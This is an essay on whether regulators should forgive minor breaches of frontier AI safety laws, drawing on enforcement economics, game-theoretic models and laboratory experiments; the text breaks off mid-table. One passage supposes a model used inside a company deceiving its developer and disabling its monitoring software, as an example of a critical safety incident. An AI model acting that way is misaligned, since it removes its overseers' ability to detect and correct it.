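# Does forgiving minor violations help or hurt compliance with AI safety rules?

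## What counts as a minor violation, and what it means to forgive one

Safety regulators regularly find breaches that have hurt nobody. For example, a factory files its inspection log a week late, or a restaurant is missing one day of fridge temperatures. The regulator can ignore the breach, warn the firm or punish it. Scholars have argued for more than forty years about which response makes the firm most likely to comply afterwards. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned AI companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties. These duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of the duties involve documents and deadlines, so a company can easily fall slightly short.

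Forgiving minor violations could improve compliance or weaken it. A firm that expects a reasonable hearing may admit its mistakes early and fix them, while a firm that expects a fine for every slip may call its lawyers and disclose the minimum. But a company that sees ten-day delays go unpunished may start to plan on them. Deliberately breaking a rule by an amount small enough to escape a response is called shading. Both predictions could be right about different firms or different kinds of leniency, so the effect depends largely on what the regulator forgives and how.

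### The terms

A minor violation is a breach that causes little or no direct harm. Driving at 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is one. An AI developer commits one if it misses its own deadline for a safety evaluation by four days. The evaluation might test, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Because the definition covers only direct harm, a minor violation can still be deliberate or conceal something serious.

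Leniency means not punishing a first or small breach, as when a police officer lets a speeding driver off with advice or an attorney general takes no action over a developer's late evaluation. Forgiveness means returning to normal, cooperative treatment after someone has answered for or corrected a breach. For example, a motoring authority may wipe a driver's penalty points after three clean years, or a regulator may drop its extra checks on a developer that has run the missing test and kept to its schedule since. A regulator can therefore be both strict and forgiving if it fines a developer promptly and then stops holding the breach against it.

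The enforcement threshold is the size or number of breaches at which the regulator starts to act, and it may be higher than the legal limit. For example, police may set a speed camera to trigger at 57 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Similarly, if an AI regulator requires incident notices within three days but never queries one that is less than a week late, the deadline is ten days in practice.

Rules can also include leniency in the form of a cure period or a safe harbour. A cure period gives a violator a fixed time to correct a breach before any penalty applies. A motorist might get two weeks to replace a broken headlight, and an AI law could give a developer thirty days to add a missing section to a model report. A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for those who meet set conditions, such as promptly disclosing and fixing the breach. Tax authorities often reduce penalties for people who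 declare hidden income before an audit begins. An AI regulator could likewise waive the fine for a developer that reports a skipped test within days and then runs it.

### Four practices that people call forgiving

The word "forgiving" covers at least four practices, and they differ most in what the regulator and the firm each learn.

The simplest way to forgive violations is not to look for them. The agency does not inspect, or it files the reports it receives without reading them. The firm learns that nobody is likely to catch it. Because the agency doesn't know what violations have occurred, it lets large ones pass along with small ones.

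An agency can also find a violation and decide not to act on it. The OECD's *Criterion 4. Responsive regulation*, part of a toolkit for inspectorates, recommends that laws allow this for violations that pose very little risk. The agency still builds up a record and may notice a pattern. But if it says nothing, the firm can't tell whether the agency tolerated the violation or missed it, and if it shows that it is tolerating the violation, the firm learns how serious a violation must be before the agency acts. The EU's AI Act began with a similar arrangement. From August 2025 developers had to comply and discussed their compliance with officials, but the European Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026.

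A warning with follow-up is more demanding. The agency tells the firm what it found, asks for a correction and comes back to check. The OECD rightly treats the return visit as part of the response, because a warning without a second visit is in effect an inspection without action. For an AI developer, the follow-up might be a regulator checking whether the next model report includes the section missing from the earlier one.

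Finally, an agency can reduce a penalty in return for disclosure. The agency can then learn of breaches it would never have found by itself, which makes this approach attractive where violations are hard to see, as they are inside an AI company.

Evidence about one practice doesn't necessarily apply to the others. If firms comply less once inspections stop, that is evidence against ending inspections, but it doesn't show whether warnings also weaken compliance.

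### Where the idea came from

The modern case for forgiving enforcement grew out of complaints about American inspectors. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan criticised legalistic inspection, in which officials cite every departure from the rulebook regardless of risk. They argued that it caused resentment and led firms to withhold information and do only what the letter of the rule required. A good inspector, in their account, would be lenient about trivial violations in exchange for effort on serious hazards.

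In 1984, John Scholz modeled this exchange as a repeated game in which each side can gain in the short run by exploiting the other, the firm by evading the rules and the agency by enforcing them to the letter. Over many rounds, both do better if the firm complies in substance and the agency stays flexible. The agency can sustain that outcome by cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it, and cooperating again once the firm complies. Forgiveness matters in this strategy, known as tit for tat, because a firm that can never regain good treatment has little reason to reform.

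Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built on these ideas in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). According to Baldwin and Black's *Really responsive regulation* (2008), Ayres and Braithwaite dismissed the long quarrel between advocates of punishment and advocates of persuasion as "sterile" and asked instead when to use each. Under their approach, responsive regulation, regulators start with persuasion and escalate to sanctions only if the firm does not cooperate. They drew the available responses as an enforcement pyramid, widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

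The lowest level is persuasion, in which an official explains the rule, asks what went wrong and agrees on a remedy with the firm. The next is a warning, which records the breach and makes clear what will follow. The third is civil penalties, which cost the firm money, and the fourth is criminal penalties, which add prosecution and the stigma of a conviction. The top two levels are suspending the firm's licence and then revoking it. Regulators should presume that every case starts with persuasion, and they should move back down when the firm begins to cooperate. The severe sanctions at the top give firms a reason to cooperate at the persuasion stage.

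A regulator who follows the pyramid does not simply ignore violations. In Braithwaite's later elaboration, as Baldwin and Black summarise it, the regulator must express disapproval systematically and explain it fully, treat the firm with respect, and escalate if the firm makes no genuine effort. Whether this approach improves compliance is an empirical question, but some objections arise from the design alone. Punishment can damage the relationship between regulator and firm, which makes it harder to de-escalate than to escalate. Competition or industry culture may influence a firm's conduct more than anything the regulator does. And where the risk is potentially catastrophic, escalating gradually may be too dangerous, so the regulator may need to begin near the top of the pyramid. This last objection clearly carries weight for AI. Baldwin and Black also report a reply to it from research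 on the Australian Tax Office, which holds that starting with persuasion preserves the sense of fairness on which voluntary compliance depends.

### What the AI rules require

The three state laws share a template centred on the safety framework, a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to write, publish and comply with such a plan if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. A developer can therefore break the law by failing to follow its own plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", in the words of the New York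 State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that companies that decline, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

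The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) give the penalties for New York, its *Reporting* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the European fines.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; summarise risks from internal use every three months; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
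| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a detailed framework; summarise internal-use risks every three months; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney General; the administering office for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028) | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours, a yearly audit and a disclosure statement | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | As in New York |
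| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; under the Code, use outside evaluators and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For one with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, while the European maximum would be $600 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts. All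 three states tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, but a low maximum leaves little room for marginal deterrence, which means keeping the penalty for a serious violation well above that for a minor one.

The laws also lack most of the pyramid's levels. California's statute provides for one formal sanction, a civil lawsuit that only the Attorney General can bring. The Attorney General could write a letter first, but the statute contains no warning stage, no cure period and no licence to suspend. New York and Illinois have a lower level in the $1,000 daily penalty ($365,000 over a year), but it covers only the disclosure statement, a filing about the company's identity, owners and contacts. The only formal response to an incident notice that arrives a day late is still a lawsuit. The EU comes closer to a graduated system. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase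 Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026.

The laws already allow some leniency. In California and Illinois, a false statement about risk breaks the law only if it is material, and statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The European Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and it must consider a developer's commitments under the Code.

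### Small breaches of early-warning duties

Duties that set a deadline or list required contents are the easiest to violate in a small way. A developer can send a quarterly risk summary in the fourth month, publish a revised framework on day 35 when the law allows 30, or omit the extent of outside evaluators' involvement from a model report. It can also depart slightly from its own framework, such as by running a promised test on a nearly final version of a model instead of the final one. Illinois auditors must state whether a developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The Illinois General Assembly did not define either phrase, so each auditor's judgment of what is material may become an enforcement threshold, and the state may never learn of smaller deviations.

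How much a small breach matters depends on the purpose of the duty. If a model report omits the list of supported languages, the public loses a convenience. Incident notices are meant to give the authorities time to respond, and the California Legislature justified the duty as a way to keep them "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". If a model in use inside a company deceives its developer and switches off the software that monitors it, and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, it counts as a critical safety incident in all three states even if nobody has been hurt. A developer that reports it a week late has committed a minor violation by the usual definition, since the delay harms no one directly. But during that week the state cannot alert federal agencies or ask whether other companies' models behave the same way, so the delay is harmless only if nothing goes wrong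 in the meantime.

The regulator is also badly placed to judge such a delay. It may not know that a notice is missing, and it learns what was in it only when the developer sends it. If leniency depends on visible harm, the regulator is therefore relying on information that the developer controls.

The rules differ in how much early warning they require. California requires a report on stolen model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, only if the theft results in death or injury. The EU Code, as Kodama and Chen set out, requires a report on such a serious security breach within five days, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. A notice sent ten days after discovery is on time in California but a week late in New York. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which may reward a company for being slow to conclude that one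 occurred. Under the rules of the New York State Senate, the period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one occurred.

Early reports are often wrong, so developers have a legitimate reason to want more time. The state laws largely address this concern, because the first notice needs only a short, plain statement of what happened and the developer may amend it later.

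## What models of enforcement predict

Most economic models of enforcement start with a firm that obeys a rule only if obeying costs less than breaking it. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which first appeared as an article in 1968, gives the underlying condition: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about its average costs, this becomes a single inequality. Let s be the amount that the firm saves by violating, p the probability that the agency detects and punishes the violation, and F the penalty. The firm complies if

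p × F ≥ s.

Suppose an AI developer could save $2 million in staff time, computing and delay by skipping a safety test that it had promised to run, and the state would find out one time in ten. The penalty would have to be at least $20 million to deter it. Under California's $1 million maximum, the developer would expect to pay at most $100,000, a twentieth of what it saved. Even if the Attorney General caught every skipped test and always won the full amount, the developer would come out $1 million ahead. In the European Union, the maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion is thirty times the necessary $20 million. Companies also worry about lawsuits, lost customers and damage to their reputations, and one would have to add those costs to F.

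An agency can get the same expected penalty from rare detection and a large fine as from frequent detection and a small one. Becker pointed out that rare detection with large fines is cheaper, because inspectors and courts use up resources while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If a developer is indifferent to risk, a one in a hundred chance of a $200 million fine deters it as well as a one in ten chance of a $20 million fine. Offenders who like risk respond more to the odds than to the size of the penalty, and Becker thought American crime figures of the time showed this pattern. A legal maximum on fines rules out the cheaper strategy. A regulator that can't raise the fine has to raise the odds of detection, which is the harder task when the violations happen inside an AI company.

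Leniency looks purely harmful in this model, because forgiving a first breach means setting F to zero for it. Becker still concluded that society should leave some offenders unpunished, because past some point preventing another offence costs more than the harm it would do. That is a reason to save money on trivial breaches, but not a reason to expect forgiveness to improve compliance. Arguments that forgiveness does improve compliance rely on facts that the inequality leaves out: firms choose between small and large breaches, they deal with the same regulator for years, and inspectors make mistakes.

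### Why small breaches should carry small penalties

Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) built on Becker's analysis but gave a different reason for limiting punishment. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. This is the argument for marginal deterrence, which means making penalties rise with the seriousness of the offense. A legal cap on penalties strengthens the argument. If California can fine a developer at most $1 million for concealing a serious incident, it has to keep fines for minor breaches low in order to punish serious ones much more heavily.

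The gap between the penalties for minor and grave breaches has to be wider still when grave breaches are harder to detect. A late incident notice is easy to detect because it is dated, while an incident that the developer never reports may never be discovered. Suppose the maximum penalty is $1 million and the state would discover a concealed incident one time in five. Concealment then costs the developer at most $200,000 on average. If the usual penalty for lateness is $300,000, a developer that has already missed the deadline can expect to save money by not reporting. To give it a financial reason to report late, the state would have to charge less than $200,000 for lateness. The theory of reduced penalties for self-reporting starts from the same comparison between the penalty for reporting and the expected penalty for concealment.

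Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out the best schedule of penalties when people can choose how far to take a harmful activity. The authority in their model monitors every level of the activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish each level differently. They found that the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm at the low end, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. This is the clearest theoretical support for leniency towards minor violations, but it assumes that the authority knows how much harm each act does. A regulator knows this for a missing list of supported languages but not for an incident notice that has not arrived.

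Stigler also explained why agencies treat first offenders gently. A first offender may have broken the rule almost by accident and be very unlikely to do it again, so a heavy penalty would achieve little. He compared choosing a penalty to a statistical problem in which the authority estimates someone's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour. A longer record gives a better estimate, which suggests penalties should rise with repetition.

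However, raising penalties for repeat violations can conflict with marginal deterrence. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* models the two policies together and concludes that pursuing both may produce an inconsistent scheme. New York's law, for example, triples the maximum penalty after the first violation, so the maximum is higher for a developer's second late notice than for concealing a catastrophe as a first violation. The state must consider severity, which should prevent the oddest results, but it can't impose more than $1 million for a first violation, however grave.

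### Harrington's two groups

In many industries inspectors visit rarely and fines are small, so Becker's condition implies that a large share of firms should violate all the time. Many of them comply anyway. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in which leniency is part of the reason. Cason and Gangadharan describe the model and test it in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006).

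The agency sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in good standing and, in the simplest version, doesn't fine them. If it catches one violating, it moves that firm to the strict group, where it inspects often and fines violators. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to good standing. Each period, each firm decides whether to comply, trying to keep its total expected costs low and giving less weight to costs further in the future.

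Suppose that complying costs 1 per period and that the firm counts a cost in the next period at 95% of the same cost today. The agency inspects with probability 0.1 in the good group and 0.5 in the strict group. After a clean inspection it releases the firm with probability 0.4, so a firm that complies in the strict group leaves it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 each period. Now take a firm that violates in good standing and complies in the strict group. Write G for its total expected cost starting from good standing and S for its total expected cost starting from the strict group:

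G = 0.95 × (0.1 × S + 0.9 × G)

S = 1 + 0.95 × (0.2 × G + 0.8 × S)

These give G ≈ 5.67 and S ≈ 8.66. If the firm violated in the strict group instead, it would never earn release and would pay the fine F in half of all periods, at a total cost of 0.5 × F ÷ 0.05, or 10 × F. It therefore complies in the strict group if 10 × F is at least 8.66, which requires a fine of about 0.87. Under a one-off rule with the same inspection rate, the fine would have to be 2, so that the expected fine of 0.5 × 2 equals the compliance cost of 1. The agency needs less than half that fine because good standing is worth about 3 to the firm, and violating in the strict group delays the firm's return to it.

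A firm in good standing violates in every period until an inspector catches it, because violating saves 1 at once, while the one-in-ten risk of a transfer to the strict group costs only about 0.28 (0.95 × 0.1 × 2.99). The firm enters the strict group with probability 0.1 and leaves with probability 0.2, so it spends two thirds of its time in good standing and complies only during the third it spends in the strict group.

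This still helps an agency with a small budget and a capped fine. On average, the agency inspects the firm in about 23% of periods. If it spread those inspections evenly and kept the fine at 0.87, the expected penalty would be 0.20 and the firm would never comply. With two groups, the firm complies a third of the time and the agency never collects a fine. This fits the pattern Harrington set out to explain, in which penalties are rare and compliance is fairly common.

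But what the firm gains from good standing is freedom to violate. An agency that looked at its own files would see firms behaving well under close inspection, earn their release and then, as far as anyone checked, cause little trouble, and it might conclude that trust was working. Making the scheme more forgiving, by raising the chance of release after a clean inspection, lowers the fine that the agency needs but also lowers compliance:

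| Chance of release after a clean inspection | Smallest fine that secures compliance in the strict group | Share of time the firm complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | All of it, once caught |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 17% |

Quick forgiveness suits an agency that can't impose a large fine, but an agency that can impose a fine of 2 does better in this model by never forgiving.

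The agency also can't fix the problem just by inspecting the strict group more often. A firm that always complied would pay 1 per period in either group, so it would lose nothing by being moved to the strict one, and only a fine in the good group could stop it from violating there. The result changes if the strict group is costlier even for firms that comply. With the same inspection rates, extra audits and delays costing the firm about 2.5 per period would be enough to make it comply in both groups. An AI regulator might impose such costs by placing evaluators inside the company or making it wait for approval before releasing a model.

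Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on firms being identical and the agency knowing their compliance costs. It may not hold when firms differ and the agency is unsure of their costs. An AI regulator would be unsure, since only the developer knows how much it saves by skipping a test. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a scheme that needs fewer inspections. The agency moves firms into the strict group at random and releases them only after a clean inspection. It doesn't need to inspect firms in good standing, which saves inspections but leaves those firms with no incentive to comply.

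The compliance that puzzled Harrington also has rival explanations. *Regulatory dealing* describes an agency that tolerates violations in some settings in return for more compliance in others, much as Bardach and Kagan's good inspector does. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) point to research outside economics that stresses social norms and corporate culture. If firms comply for those reasons, Harrington's model overstates how much firms in good standing will violate the rules. In laboratory tests of the model, people's behaviour also shifts less sharply than it predicts.

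### Honest mistakes and deliberate shading

In Harrington's model, an inspection always reveals the truth. Real agencies must rely on noisy monitoring, which sometimes flags honest firms and misses dishonest ones. Suppose a regulator checks an AI developer on 20 items a quarter, such as filing dates, required sections and promised tests. An honest developer that takes reasonable care still lapses on 5% of items. A dishonest developer lapses on 10%, because it skips some on purpose. The regulator can see each lapse but can't tell why it happened.

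If the regulator punishes any lapse, it will punish the honest developer in 64% of quarters, since the chance of 20 clean items is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. If it tolerates two lapses and acts on three, that figure falls to about 8%, but it then catches the shading developer in only about 32% of quarters, compared with 88% under the strict rule.

The strict rule deters shading no better than the tolerant rule. A developer deciding whether to shade compares its chance of punishment if it shades with its chance if it doesn't. Shading raises that chance by 24 percentage points under the strict rule and by 25 under the tolerant rule. Stigler argued more generally that courts encourage crime when they convict innocent people, because this reduces what a person gains by staying innocent. In this example, tolerating two lapses spares honest developers most of their penalties and leaves the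 incentive to be honest almost unchanged.

Punishing every apparent breach also damages the longer relationship. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. The firms can't see one another's output, only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume cooperating. In the model, no firm ever cheats, and all of them know that a low price means weak demand. They carry out the punishment anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each of them would gain by overproducing.

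An agency can't excuse every ambiguous signal, but it can limit how long the consequences last. In an example that Green and Porter matched roughly to estimates for American railways in the 1880s, a cartel has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each week of cooperation, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore cooperates 80% of the time. If punishment lasted for ever, cooperation would end after 40 weeks on average, even though nobody had cheated.

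By the same arithmetic, if each penalty from the AI regulator brought a year of strict treatment, an honest developer would be in good standing only 28% of the time if the regulator punished any lapse, and 77% of the time if it tolerated two. A permanent blacklist would do the most damage. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version of the two-group model that adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. Adding this group greatly reduces violations when inspectors never err, but if they sometimes mistake compliance for violation, every firm eventually ends up in it. A regulator that inspected a tenth of the time and acted on any lapse would blacklist the average honest developer within about four years.

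Tit for tat, the strategy in Scholz's model, has a similar weakness. If the regulator mistakes an honest delay for cheating and penalizes it, a company playing the same strategy withholds cooperation in return. The regulator punishes that too, and the two can go on retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. The regulator can end the cycle by returning to normal treatment once the company has corrected the lapse.

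However, a developer can exploit this tolerance by counting its lapses. The 32% figure applies to a shading developer that skips items without keeping count. Suppose instead that it waits until late in the quarter, counts its honest mistakes and then skips just enough items to bring the total to two. Over two years, it can add about nine deliberate lapses to roughly eight honest ones, with no greater risk of punishment than an honest developer.

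One partial remedy is to judge the record over a long period. In *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, the economist Roy Radner (1981) considered a principal who relies on an agent's effort but can't observe it directly. He showed that the two can sustain nearly full cooperation if the relationship repeats often enough. In later work he described review strategies, in which the principal adds up the agent's performance over a stretch of time. If the total is satisfactory, a new review begins. If it isn't, a penalty phase comes before the next review. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long review, so a poor total is much stronger evidence that the agent held back effort than a poor quarter is.

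In the example, the regulator could count lapses over eight quarters, or 160 items, and act at 14. An honest developer would have about eight lapses and a shading one about 16. The tally flags about 3% of honest developers and about three quarters of shading ones. A fair comparison with the quarterly rules has to cover the same two years:

| When the regulator acts | Chance of acting against an honest developer | Chance of acting against a shading developer | Difference |
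|---|---|---|---|
| Over one quarter: any lapse | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| Over one quarter: three or more lapses | 8% | 32% | 25 points |
| Over eight quarters: three or more lapses in any quarter | 47% | 96% | 49 points |
| Over eight quarters: five or more lapses in any quarter | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| Over eight quarters: 14 or more lapses in total | 3% | 74% | 71 points |

A regulator that tolerates two lapses a quarter catches nearly every shading developer at some point in two years, but it also catches almost half of the honest ones. If it raises the quarterly limit until honest developers are about as unlikely to be caught as they are under the tally, it catches only 30% of the shading ones.

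The tally is much worse at spotting mild shading. A developer that lapses on 7% of items would escape about three times in four. The tally is also slow. Radner noted that reliable evidence takes time to build up, so the threat of a later penalty deters an agent less the more it discounts the future. A developer that knows the limit can also plan around it. With five lapses after six quarters, it could fail eight of its last 40 items and still finish with 13. Even so, a developer that counted carefully could add only about five deliberate lapses in two years, compared with nine under the quarterly rule.

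Keeping the running total secret would make such planning harder. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compared schemes in which only the principal sees the performance signals with schemes in which both sides see them. Secrecy makes more outcomes possible, but they found that the gain is small, because inefficiency shrinks at essentially the same rate in both cases as the parties become more patient. A regulator therefore loses fairly little, at least with patient companies, by telling each company its running total. It could do so in a warning that also names the lapses.

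### What forgiveness should cost

A tally helps the regulator decide when to act, but not what a company should have to do to regain normal treatment. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) examined this question with a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100 players.

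Pairs of players meet for about ten rounds. In each round a player either defects or cooperates, and a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 2. Before the first round, the two may agree to cooperate throughout. Whoever breaks the agreement gives the partner 4, and the agreement ends. Players sometimes defect by accident, in 1% of rounds in some runs and 10% in others. In the version without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept to them, and defected for the rest of the game once a partner had broken one.

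The researchers then let a player who had defected keep the agreement alive by apologising with a payment to the partner. When the apology cost more than 1, the price of cooperating, the most successful players were those who cooperated, apologised for their accidents and forgave others. They did best when it cost between 1 and 4. When it cost less than 1, defecting and apologising was cheaper than cooperating, so players who did this on purpose every round took over, and there was less cooperation than under revenge alone. But when the apology cost around 7 and accidents were frequent, revenge again became the better strategy.

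A letter of regret would be too cheap an apology to justify forgiving the developer that saved $2 million by skipping a test. Even an order to run the test afterwards might be too cheap, because the developer would already have gained from releasing its model early. The regulator would need to add a cost that cancelled the gain, such as an independent audit at the developer's expense. The model supports this reasoning more than it supports any particular figure. Its players are equals who compensate each other, whereas a skipped test endangers people other than the regulator. Its strategies also spread by imitation, which can't happen in the same way among a handful of frontier developers.

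### Where AI developers depart from the models

These models describe industries with many similar firms and inspectors who understand what they see. Harrington's agency leaves firms in good standing alone because it lacks the resources to inspect every firm. A regulator of frontier AI has only a few companies to watch. If there were five or six, it could keep all of them under constant close inspection, which would remove one of the main reasons for leniency.

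It is less clear whether close inspection would reveal much. If inspectors in Harrington's example missed half of the violations they looked at, the fine needed in the strict group would rise from 0.87 to about 2.7. Missed violations would weaken a forgiving scheme because violating developers would pay fines less often and some would leave the strict group by passing inspections they should have failed. Such misses seem likely in AI, where an inspector may have to judge whether a company tested the right version of a model or tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability.

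All of the arguments for forgiveness also depend on repeated dealings between firm and regulator, in which a firm gives up a gain today because it values good treatment later. If the firm in Harrington's example counted next period's costs at half of today's instead of 95%, the fine would have to be 1.69, close to the one-off figure of 2. A developer that believes the next model will decide who leads the industry may discount next year's good standing about that heavily. The tally has a related problem. A developer may release several generations of models in eight quarters, and the people and procedures that produced the early lapses may be gone by the time the regulator acts.

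The models also assume that no single round matters very much. Harrington's agency accepts violations two thirds of the time, and Radner's principal waits for a pattern. Such tolerance is reasonable for late paperwork, where the regulator can learn from the first few breaches without much harm, but it makes no sense for a failure to contain a dangerous model, where the first breach could do more harm than later good behaviour could make up for. Duties to prevent such failures also produce too few observations for a regulator to tell bad luck from shading statistically, since a developer might run only a handful of decisive tests on each model.

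*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses how the developer of a general-purpose AI model and the specialist companies that adapt it invest in safety. It finds that a weak safety standard for the specialists alone can make the final products less safe, because the developer invests less in safety once it knows that the specialists must make up the difference. The same incentive suggests that developers might also invest less if a regulator were lenient with them and strict with the companies downstream. But the analysis assumes penalties are strict and everyone meets the standard that applies to them, so it doesn't cover regulators that tolerate small shortfalls.

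Forgiveness works in these models because a firm that abuses it faces harsher treatment. Harrington's strict group requires a fine of at least 0.87 times the compliance cost. With California's $1 million maximum and the example's inspection rates, a lenient two-group scheme could deter violations that save up to about $1.2 million per period, compared with $500,000 under a one-off rule. The developer that saves $2 million by skipping a test would still skip it. To deter that developer, the state would need a more costly sanction, such as delaying a release, and the developer would have to believe that officials would use it against one of the country's most valuable companies.

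## What laboratory experiments show

The models in the previous section assume that people find their best strategy and stick to it. Experiments can test this assumption because the researcher sets the payoffs and penalties and records every choice, including violations that a real inspector would miss.

### Cooperation when moves go wrong by accident

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In each round, a player could cooperate by paying 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, or defect by paying nothing. Thirty points were worth a dollar. After every round the pair had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing,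 so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. Most people played with around 11 partners.

In the main sessions, the computer reversed one in eight intended moves. Players knew this rate and knew when their own move had been reversed, but they could see only their partner's final move, not the intended one. A player who saw a defection was in much the same position as a regulator who sees a missed deadline but not the reason for it.

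The researchers called a strategy lenient if it does not punish a first defection, and forgiving if it goes back to cooperating after a punishment. Tit for tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it punishes even a first defection. Tit for two tats is both, since it defects only after two defections in a row. A player who overlooks one bad round but defects permanently after two in a row is lenient but unforgiving.

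In the last four games of a session, when players had some experience, they cooperated in 32% of rounds when cooperating gave the partner 3 points, 49% when it gave 4, and about 60% when it gave 5 or 8. They let 29% of first defections pass at the lowest gain and about two thirds at the others. Forgiveness was more common only at the two largest gains. Players went back to cooperating in 15% to 18% of the rounds after a punishment when the gain was 3 or 4 points, and in about a third when it was 5 or 8.

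The researchers then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated what each would earn against that mix. The table gives the expected points per partner for some of them:

| Strategy | Gain of 3 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 5 | Gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect for ever after any defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Defect for ever after two rounds in a row with a defection | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
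| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect once, then play tit for two tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

At the lowest gain, cooperation can't last in a game with this much noise, and leniency lost money. The best strategy in use was lenient but unforgiving at a gain of 4, and both lenient and forgiving at a gain of 8. Even at a gain of 8, tit for two tats beat tit for tat by only about 2%, while players who gave up on a partner after a single defection earned 19% less. Most of the benefit came from willingness to resume cooperation, or at least from not ending it over one defection, rather than from letting the first defection go unpunished.

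Accidents seem to have made people more lenient. At a gain of 8, they let 42% of first defections pass when the computer made no errors and 77% when it reversed one move in 16. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

The last row of the table is the laboratory version of shading. A player who defected deliberately in the first round and then behaved well would have earned slightly more than anyone using tit for two tats, because lenient partners would have taken the defection for an accident. The researchers found no sign that people did this when it would have earned them more. But tit for two tats isn't stable, because if everyone used it, a player who alternated between defecting and cooperating would earn more than the others.

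The experiment has since been replicated. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments under analysis plans published in advance, and 11 produced a significant effect in the original direction. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this experiment among the successes. Dreber worked on both the original experiment and the replication project. The project tested only one main effect per paper, so the successful replication provides little evidence for the ranking of strategies in the table.

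### What changes when intentions are visible

In *It's the thought that counts* (2015), Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber ran the game again but showed players what their partner had meant to do as well as what happened. They compared these sessions with others in which intentions were hidden or the computer made no errors. The share of rounds in which people cooperated was:

| Partner's gain | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
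|---|---|---|---|
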